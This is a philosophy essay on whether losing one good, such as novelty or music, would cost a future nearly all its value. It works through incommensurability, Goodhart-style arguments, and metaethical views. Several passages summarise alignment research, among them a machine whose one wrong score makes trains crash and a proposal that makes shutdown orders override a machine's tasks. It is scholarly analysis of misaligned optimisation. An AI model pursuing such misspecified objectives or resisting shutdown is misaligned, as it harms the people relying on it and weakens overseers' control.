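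The gambles give the same result. At a rate of 2, a certain future without the good is better than an even chance of the full future or extinction, because the gamble has an expected value of only 6. At a rate of 50, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 30. So the two are incommensurable. The same is true for any chance of the full future between 17% and 83%, so no single probability fixes the value of the future without the good.

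According to the fragility thesis, *nearly all* the value is lost, which is a stronger claim. If "nearly all" means at least 90%, the thesis is false at every rate from 2 to 50, because the future keeps at least a sixth of its value even at 50. The thesis would be true at every admissible rate only if the lowest were at least 90.

If we triple the other goods, the future without the good is better than the full future at rates below 20 and worse at rates above 20, so the extra goods don't definitely make up for the loss. But even at the highest rate, this future has half the value of the full one, so we can rule out that most of the value is lost.

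We can say something about the size of a loss without a complete ranking. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite work by Erik Carlson showing that some views on which certain things are incomparable still allow measurement on a ratio scale.

The example assumes that the ten units of other goods are still there. If the missing good is consciousness, and everything else depends on it, the future is worth zero at every exchange rate, again because of the dependence.

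### When optimisation does the damage

In each of Yudkowsky's three cases, a mind lacks one value, which is different from a future lacking one good. The mind that doesn't object to repetition still has almost all the other human values, but the future it creates has no new friendships, discoveries or works of art. Leaving one value out of a mind can lead to a future that lacks most of what humans value.

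Carlsmith thinks the broad lesson people take from Yudkowsky's work is that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead somewhere valueless. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen involves a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Among familiar options, slightly wrong values and the right ones mostly recommend the same things.
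2. A very powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of options, most of them unlike anything familiar.
3. In this larger range, the two sets of values no longer go together.
4. So the option that scores best on the wrong values is, as far as the right values are concerned, like one picked at random.
5. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive and says its supporters need to explain when and why the link between the two sets of values breaks down in step 3. He also cites Katja Grace's reply that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways for values to be slightly different. Leaving out consciousness altogether is not a typical small error, so that example can't show that small errors in general would be disastrous.

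This argument would apply even if there were only one basic good. Carlsmith asks what stops utilitarians who care only about pleasure from splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Each group might then find the others' ideal futures almost worthless, even though they all believe in a single good. The argument is also a prediction about what a powerful mind would choose, whereas the argument from plural goods is about how much a given future is worth.

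Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove related results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one example, a machine controls two sets of points at a railway junction, with four possible settings. It scores three of them as people would, but gives its highest score to the fourth, which makes the trains crash. That one wrong score is enough to cause a disaster, even though no good is missing from the machine's values.

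Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell earlier identified conditions under which leaving one of the things people care about out of a machine's objective always leads to catastrophe. Cross and colleagues show that including all of them may not be enough if the machine makes the wrong trade-offs. Suppose a machine divides ten units of resources between a and b. People value the result at 2a + b, but the machine maximizes a + 2b. People would put all ten units into a, for a value of 20. The machine puts them all into b, which people value at only 10, so half of the possible value is lost.

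How bad this can get depends on how the goods combine. Cross and colleagues prove that the worst case is the outcome people like least among those where you can't increase one good without reducing another. In our example, that outcome still has half the value of the best one. But if the value to people were close to the *product* of a and b, an even split would be worth about 25, and spending everything on b would be worth almost nothing. So optimisation can make a future fragile even if it starts with some of each good, and it does so more easily if the goods are complementary. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that such harmful values are possible, not that training is likely to produce them.

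Incommensurability can add to this problem. Suppose a civilisation could produce either 6 units of the disputed good or 60 units of everything else, and it is admissible to value each unit of the disputed good at anywhere from 2 to 50 units of everything else. At a rate of 2, the 6 units are worth 12, a fifth as much as the 60. At a rate of 50, they are worth 300, five times as much as the 60. An optimiser that uses one of these rates will bring about a future that, at the other rate, seems to have lost 80% of the value it could have had. Yet neither future is worse than the other overall, so this isn't the kind of loss that the fragility thesis describes.

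### Recent arguments about AI and the long-term future

Several recent papers use incommensurability to draw conclusions about AI. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that nobody can write down human values once and for all and leave a machine to follow them. One reason comes from Berlin. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If liberty and equality have no common measure, Spizzirri argues, no such function can fully represent human values.

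This follows if the lack of a common measure leaves some outcomes unranked. It may not, since the diagonal of a square is longer than its side even though the two have no common measure. A designer could respond by giving the machine several utility functions, one for each admissible rate. Spizzirri replies that the machine still has to act. A system that moderates online posts must either remove a post or leave it up, even if free expression and safety have no correct weights. It can weigh them anyway, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. In Spizzirri's view, a machine that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be said to follow human values.

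That seems too strict, because someone who can't rank law and music and chooses law on a whim hasn't acted against their own values. Incommensurability may also make it easier to avoid a mistake. If only one exchange rate is correct, a machine that uses a different one may bring about a worse future, but if every rate from 2 to 50 is admissible, a machine that uses any of them will choose a future that isn't worse than any other available one.

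Spizzirri has a better case about changing values, arguing that powerful systems will change the world so much that an old description of honesty or consent no longer fits. This is a reason to keep revising the description, but it doesn't show how much value would be lost if one good were missing.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish incommensurability from superiority. They study a machine that learns what a person wants from the person's choices and can either act or let the person decide. In their model, the machine always lets a fully rational person decide. But people who have to choose between options they can't rank may pick one today and the other tomorrow. They then look irrational to the machine, which can weaken its reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore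 recommend letting people say that they can't rank two options.

They solve a different problem, which is how to get a machine to accept being shut down. They give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over the machine's tasks, so ignoring it would be worse however much good the machine could do by carrying on. This is a kind of superiority, not incommensurability. Designers would adopt this rule for safety, and it doesn't imply that a future in which a machine once ignored it would have lost nearly all its value.

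*Culture in the Code* (2026) draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's argument that we distort some goods by putting them on a common scale. It points out that someone with the same social function can't replace a treasured friend. That is a good objection to any system that treats people as interchangeable, but it leaves open whether other goods could outweigh the loss of an irreplaceable friend.

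Similar ideas bear on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of our most important moral tasks. Longtermists often multiply the number of future lives at stake by the chance of affecting them. Suppose one policy would certainly save ten million people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about twenty trillion good lives. The second policy has an expected gain of twenty million lives, so it ranks higher on this calculation. Chang's work suggests that the two policies may instead be on a par, in which case it is reasonable to choose either.

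This may be right when the totals are fairly close. Suppose it is reasonable to count saving a life now as worth anywhere from 1 to 50 expected future lives. Saving the ten million people is then worth between 10 million and 500 million future lives, and the expected gain of 20 million falls inside that range. But if the future could contain a thousand times as many lives, the expected gain would be 20 billion, which is larger even at the rate of 50 to 1. Longtermists often have even bigger numbers in mind. A critic can resist them in those cases only with a range that has no upper limit or with an objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and that objection does not depend on incommensurability.

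Larry Temkin's claim that "better than" is not transitive would be a more serious problem. If rankings of futures can be circular, no set of numbers can represent how good the futures are. Longtermist totals and the gamble measure would both lose their basis, so a critic who accepts Temkin's claim could no longer use the gamble measure to say that a future without novelty has lost 99% of its value.

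## Checking whether the verdict depends on what values are

Two people can agree that Yudkowsky's endless replay would be nearly worthless and still disagree about why. One might think novelty would be good even if nobody had ever cared about it, while the other thinks it is good only because people care about it. This is a disagreement in metaethics, the study of what values are, and according to the last step of the argument for fragility, it doesn't affect the verdict that the replay would be nearly worthless.

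That step concerns only how much value a future would lose. Metaethics bears more directly on Yudkowsky's separate prediction that a future not shaped by human values will lack what is good, because other minds might be able to discover values for themselves.

### Whether other minds would keep the good

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky traces the human dislike of repetition to evolution. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and they evolved a desire for novelty itself rather than a desire to explore only when it was useful. A mind with a different history need not share that desire.

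Someone who has just moved to a town and cares only about eating well will try several restaurants, then keep going back to the best one. Yudkowsky expects most possible minds to treat everything this way, exploring for as long as it is useful and then repeating the best option they have found.

One objection is that competition would eliminate minds that stopped exploring. It might, as long as they had rivals and their surroundings kept changing. That could preserve some novelty even if nobody wanted novelty for its own sake. But competition rewards only useful exploration, so it might not protect new kinds of music, and it would end if one mind gained control of everything.

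Yudkowsky also considers the reply that a superintelligent mind would notice that its goals were wrong and change them. This reply appeals to realism, the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks or wants. If novelty is good in this way, a capable mind might discover that, just as it might discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It wouldn't matter that only human brains now contain the standard for a better future, since other minds could have worked out the proof about primes when only human brains contained it.

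But the mind would also have to be motivated by what it discovered. A mind that wants only paperclips might learn that novelty is good and find this irrelevant. It could also see that caring about novelty would lead it to make fewer paperclips, which by its own standards is a reason not to start caring.

Some realists think nobody can fully understand that something is good without being drawn to it, which gives them a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's prediction. Others think a mind could know exactly what is good and not care, so their realism gives them no reason to expect a better future than he does.

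The discovery could also go the other way. Suppose a very capable mind thought carefully about novelty and concluded that it had never been valuable for its own sake. For a realist, this would be some evidence that the replay isn't so bad, but it would be no evidence for someone who thinks that novelty is good because humans care about it.

Philosophers who call values "objective" aren't always realists of the kind this reply needs. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, insists that the many human values are objective, and denies that a disagreement over kindness and concentration camps is like one over milk in coffee. By "objective" he means that pursuing these values is part of being human. He thinks their number is limited ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that anyone with enough imagination can understand why another human being would pursue one. That gives no reason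 to expect the same values in a mind that isn't human, so someone can agree with Berlin about objectivity and with Yudkowsky about the future.

Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, argues that some values, such as those of opera and intimate friendship, exist only if a social practice sustains them or once did. He thinks that once a value exists, it applies everywhere, so he isn't a relativist. But before there can be good operas or close friendships, people have to know something about what makes them good and try to achieve it.

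If Raz is right, goods such as friendship and art won't arise by accident in a future where nobody pursues them. He makes exceptions for goods that can exist without a sustaining practice, including sensual pleasure, the beauty of nature and freedom. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore more plausible for friendship and art than for pleasure or the beauty of nature.

### Objective goods and what they are worth

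How much value a future would lose depends on the structure of value, meaning which goods there are and how they combine. A loss may be very large, or impossible to make up for, if the range of exchange rates between goods has no upper limit, if one good outranks the others, or if goods multiply or depend on each other. We can ask whether each metaethical view allows such structures, and what would count as evidence for them.

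A realist can accept any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin points out that whether values are plural is logically separate from whether they are objective, although writers on the subject often run the two together. The entry also distinguishes three strengths of incommensurability, each of which is compatible with objective values:

- On the weak view, values have no common unit but do have a fixed order of importance. If the order is strict enough, no amount of a lower value makes up for losing a higher one.
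- On the moderate view, there is no single scale or principle for weighing values, but people can still weigh them case by case. Other goods may then compensate for a loss.
- On the radical view, no comparison between values is possible, so other goods can't compensate for a loss, but the outcome isn't worse either.

Berlin goes further than the weak view, but according to the entry, it is unclear whether he holds the moderate or the radical one. His insistence that values are objective doesn't show which.

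Berlin's evidence doesn't settle the question either. In the part of his 1958 lecture reprinted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he says we have no guarantee in advance that all true values fit together, so we have to rely on observation. The hard choices we see people make are good evidence that values conflict. But the people he has in mind give up some liberty or some equality, and nobody has observed a whole future with no liberty or no equality.

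Berlin and Raz both think that some values have a beginning. Berlin suggests that early Romanticism probably created the idea that variety of opinion is a good thing, and that nobody before the eighteenth century could have accepted it. Raz asks whether it makes sense to say that when Haydn transformed the string quartet, he discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed.

If some goods come into existence in this way, lacking one of them can't always be a disaster. The world of 1400 had no opera, and hardly anyone thinks it was nearly worthless for that reason. There may also be countless art forms that nobody will ever invent, and every future we can imagine would lack most of them.

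Raz helps explain this by distinguishing a novel that nobody will ever read from a friendship that never forms. The novel's value remains unfulfilled, and we may feel that it has gone to waste. But if two people never become friends, there is no friendship whose value has gone to waste. So a future in which people have forgotten all the music in their archives differs from one in which nobody ever composed any.

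This doesn't make the second future harmless, because Raz adds that the lives of people with no friends at all may lack something. We then need to know how much they lack, and we can't work that out from the fact that friendship depends on a social practice.

### Reading the structure off people's attitudes

Other views explain value through attitudes. On Rabinowicz's fitting-attitude account, one future is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it. Extra years of life would then never compensate for the loss of music if, however many years we added, it remained permissible to prefer the musical world. To show that the quiet world was *worse*, we would need the stronger claim that everyone was required to prefer the musical one.

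The account allows both possibilities but guarantees neither. In *Value Relations Revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) notes that the account opens up "a multiplicity of different types of value relationships". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on incommensurable values counts 15, though Rabinowicz regards them only as logical possibilities. To find out which holds between two futures, we have to argue about which preferences are reasonable. The account leaves open what makes a preference reasonable, so realists and their opponents can both use it.

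Subjectivists start from what people actually want rather than what is reasonable. Suppose Maria would choose the quiet world if it offered more than 50 extra years and the musical world if it offered fewer than 2, and has no settled preference in between. Her attitudes have the same structure as the range of exchange rates from 2 to 50. For someone who would choose the musical world no matter how many extra years the quiet one offered, music outranks any number of years. The evidence in both cases is what people choose and say, and how well their answers survive further questions.

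Preferences can change, though. If Maria loses interest in music as she gets older, the top of her range may fall from 50 years to 5, and ten extra years would then more than compensate her. A realist would have to ask whether Maria had corrected a mistake or stopped noticing something valuable. A subjectivist may find no mistake in either her old preference or her new one.

Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, think that people who call something good are expressing an attitude towards it, not describing it or reporting what they want. An expressivist can easily say that music outranks any number of extra years, thereby expressing a preference for the musical world that no number of years would change.

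It is harder to say what attitude a judgment of incommensurability expresses. If I say that neither world is better and that they aren't equally good, I am not expressing a preference or indifference, and I don't just mean that I haven't decided. Perhaps I am expressing tolerance of people who prefer either world. That would bring expressivism close to Rabinowicz's account of parity.

Expressivists also don't have to say that music would lose its value if people stopped caring about it. They can condemn a future in which nobody misses music, because the attitudes they express are the ones they have now.

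### Commitments and vague words

Whatever values are, a series of choices between incommensurable goods can leave someone worse off, even if no single choice does. Suppose a civilisation gives up its music for ten extra years of life, then gives up the ten years for music that is only nine-tenths as valuable. If the original music was worth between 2 and 50 years, the inferior music is worth between 1.8 and 45. Ten years falls within both ranges, so neither exchange was for the worse, but the civilisation ends up with inferior music and no extra years.

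The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who keeps switching between careers in law and music. Broome thinks that ending up worse off in this way isn't irrational if the person disowns the earlier choice. Chang answers that choosing between options on a par can create a new reason to stick with the chosen option.

Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, calls some reasons "given" and says that others exist because of an act of will. This distinction is meant to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another has most reason to teach. The main example in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* is romantic love. A promise gives us a reason because a rule already says that we should keep promises. But on Chang's view, committing to someone you love itself creates the special reasons you have in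 that relationship.

A civilisation that committed itself to music could therefore have most reason to keep it, even if ten extra years would have been just as reasonable a choice. This gives people another way to explain why they shouldn't trade some goods away, but it doesn't show that losing music would be a disaster. According to the encyclopedia, Chang thinks reasons created by a commitment apply only when the given reasons don't settle what to do, so a commitment to music couldn't justify refusing sixty extra years if sixty were clearly better. A civilisation that had committed itself to long life would have no such reason to prefer music.

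If incommensurability is vagueness, it depends even less on metaethics. Chang, who rejects this view, gives an example of how vagueness can affect comparisons. If it is unclear whether Mary is happy and unclear whether John is, it may also be unclear which of them is happier. This could be so whether happiness is good in itself or good only because people want it. Making the word "happy" more precise may give an answer, but it won't teach us anything new about Mary or John.

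### A world in which everything is replaceable

Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, thinks that both sides in the debate over whether values are incommensurable are mistaken. In his view, we have to presuppose incommensurability to have morality as we know it, so it isn't the kind of claim that can be morally true or false.

Reiff starts from David Hume's idea that people need principles of justice only because resources and generosity are limited. He imagines a world of superabundance, where anyone can replace anything, even a person, at no cost. People there could still wrong each other. In the film *The Prestige*, a magician tests a machine that makes a perfect duplicate of him, then shoots the duplicate. The magician could easily make another, but the dead man had a future of his own, and nobody asked him if he was willing to give it up.

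Now suppose that all values in this world are also commensurable. The argument continues roughly like this:

1. For any harm, some package of goods is worth exactly as much as what the victim lost.
2. Since supplies are unlimited, the wrongdoer can always provide that package.
3. Victims who receive it are indifferent between what happened and never having been harmed.
4. So nobody has a reason to avoid doing wrong rather than do it and pay full compensation.
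5. But morality as we know it isn't a price list, and it does give people a reason not to do wrong in the first place.
6. So morality as we know it presupposes that values are not all commensurable.

In practice, supplies are limited and wrongdoers often can't pay full compensation. Reiff doesn't think this fully explains our moral views, because most people object to the injury itself, not only to the shortage of things that could make up for it.

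One problem is that incommensurability doesn't guarantee that some harms can't be compensated. Suppose a careless driver leaves someone unable to enjoy music, and that enjoying music is worth between 2 and 50 years of healthy life. Ten extra years would be incommensurable with the loss, but in a world of superabundance the driver could provide sixty. To rule this out, Reiff needs a range with no upper limit, or a good that outranks the others. He finds it implausible that any value has absolute priority over another, and thinks that even if one did, several lesser values together might still make up for its loss.

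Step 4 is also doubtful. If a stranger breaks into your house, reads your diary and leaves so much money that you are glad it happened, you may still think that the stranger wronged you. The money more than makes up for the intrusion, so the wrong can't consist in uncompensated harm. A better explanation is that it was up to you who read your diary, which doesn't require any two goods to be incommensurable.

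Reiff anticipates this kind of objection. He says that even people who put duties before results have to take results into account, and that if two acts have the same effects in all relevant respects, it is hard to see how only one could be wrong. But two outcomes can be equally good and still differ in a relevant respect, such as whether a stranger read your diary without asking.

Even if morality did presuppose that some values are incommensurable, that claim would still be true or false. Reiff compares it to the rejection of hard determinism, the view that nobody has free will and so nobody is morally responsible. Morality as we know it may require us to reject hard determinism, but hard determinism could still be true. Similarly, we might need to believe that some values are incommensurable even if none are.

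His conclusion is also too general to show much about lost goods. He argues that important incommensurabilities must be widespread, but not that they hold between any particular goods, such as novelty and happiness. His argument is about people who wrong each other, whereas a future might lose its music through a virus that was nobody's fault.

### The same structure gives the same loss

So none of these views settles whether a lost good can be compensated. To see why, we can apply some simple structures to the endless replay. Suppose the replay scores 1 for pleasure and 0.01 for novelty, while a full future scores 1 for both.

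| How the goods combine | Value the replay keeps | How a realist might put it | How a subjectivist might put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure counts | 100% | Pleasure is the only thing good in itself | I want only pleasure |
| Pleasure and novelty add up equally | About 50% | Each is good, with or without the other | I want each, with or without the other |
| Pleasure and novelty multiply | 1% | Pleasure is good in proportion to how new it is | I want pleasure in proportion to how new it is |

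The percentages depend on the structure of value a person accepts, not on whether that person is a realist or a subjectivist. A realist and a subjectivist who both think the goods multiply will agree that the replay has lost 99% of its value, while two realists may disagree completely if one is a hedonist. The hedonist recognises only one basic good, so incommensurability between basic goods can't arise for them. A subjectivist may recognise dozens of goods and be unable to rank many combinations of them.

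*Grounding practical normativity* (Chang, 2013) distinguishes two questions. The first is which features of an action give us a reason to do it, and one possible answer is that the action would maximise happiness. The second is a metaphysical question about what makes anything a reason at all. How bad it would be to lose novelty is a question of the first kind, and people can agree on the answer while disagreeing about what makes anything a reason.

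So the last step of the argument for fragility is partly right. If a certain structure makes a loss nearly total, it does so whatever values are. But that doesn't help to establish that value has such a structure, and a metaethical theory can't establish it either. Defenders of the fragility thesis have to argue about what pleasure, novelty and friendship are each worth without the others.

### Where metaethics does make a difference

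The most obvious exception is nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. A nihilist can't agree that a future without novelty has lost nearly all its value, because they don't think any future has value to lose.

In Raz's argument about companionship and money, incommensurability comes from social convention. Suppose friendship is beyond price only because friends, by convention, refuse to sell it. If the convention died out, enough money might compensate someone for losing a friend. A realist who thought friendship was beyond price would say that it still was, and that people no longer recognized this.

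Raz's 2001 lectures suggest a partial answer by distinguishing values that need a practice to come into existence from values that are good partly *because* people treat them as good. Greek tragedy kept its distinctive excellence after the practices that produced it had disappeared. Flowers are suitable birthday presents because people think they are, though that isn't why lilies are beautiful. If the value of friendship is like that of tragedy, it would survive the end of the convention, but if the refusal to sell a friend is more like giving flowers, part of the structure would disappear.

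This does limit neutrality, but it doesn't refute the claim that the same structure gives the same loss, because the structure changes when the convention dies out. Metaethics here affects whether people can change the structure by changing their customs.

The same problem arises on a larger scale for subjectivists. Suppose a civilisation gives up novelty and uses a harmless drug to remove everyone's wish for it. The civilisation may have lost nothing if value depends on the wishes of whoever is alive at the time, but nearly everything if value depends on our wishes. Subjectivists therefore have to say whose wishes count, since their answer can reverse the verdict on the same future.

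Much of this disagreement is again about which goods there are, even though metaethics seems to decide how bad the loss is. Realists can disagree about the case among themselves. One realist can think that, as a matter of objective fact, the only thing good for people is getting what they want, in which case the drug has done no harm. Another can think that novelty is good for people whether they want it or not.

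Metaethics also affects what we can learn from gambles about the size of a loss. If you would rather risk extinction for a small chance of the best future than have the replay for certain, a subjectivist can take your choice as a direct measure of how little the replay is worth to you. A realist has to ask whether your choice reflects the value of the replay or just your attitude to risk. For a realist, such choices are only evidence of how much value has been lost, and two people could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same choices.

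On Elizabeth Anderson's account, comparisons that serve no practical purpose are neither true nor false. Most people will never have a practical reason to compare two futures that last for billions of years. The claim that one of these futures has lost nearly all its value might therefore be neither true nor false until somebody has to choose between them.
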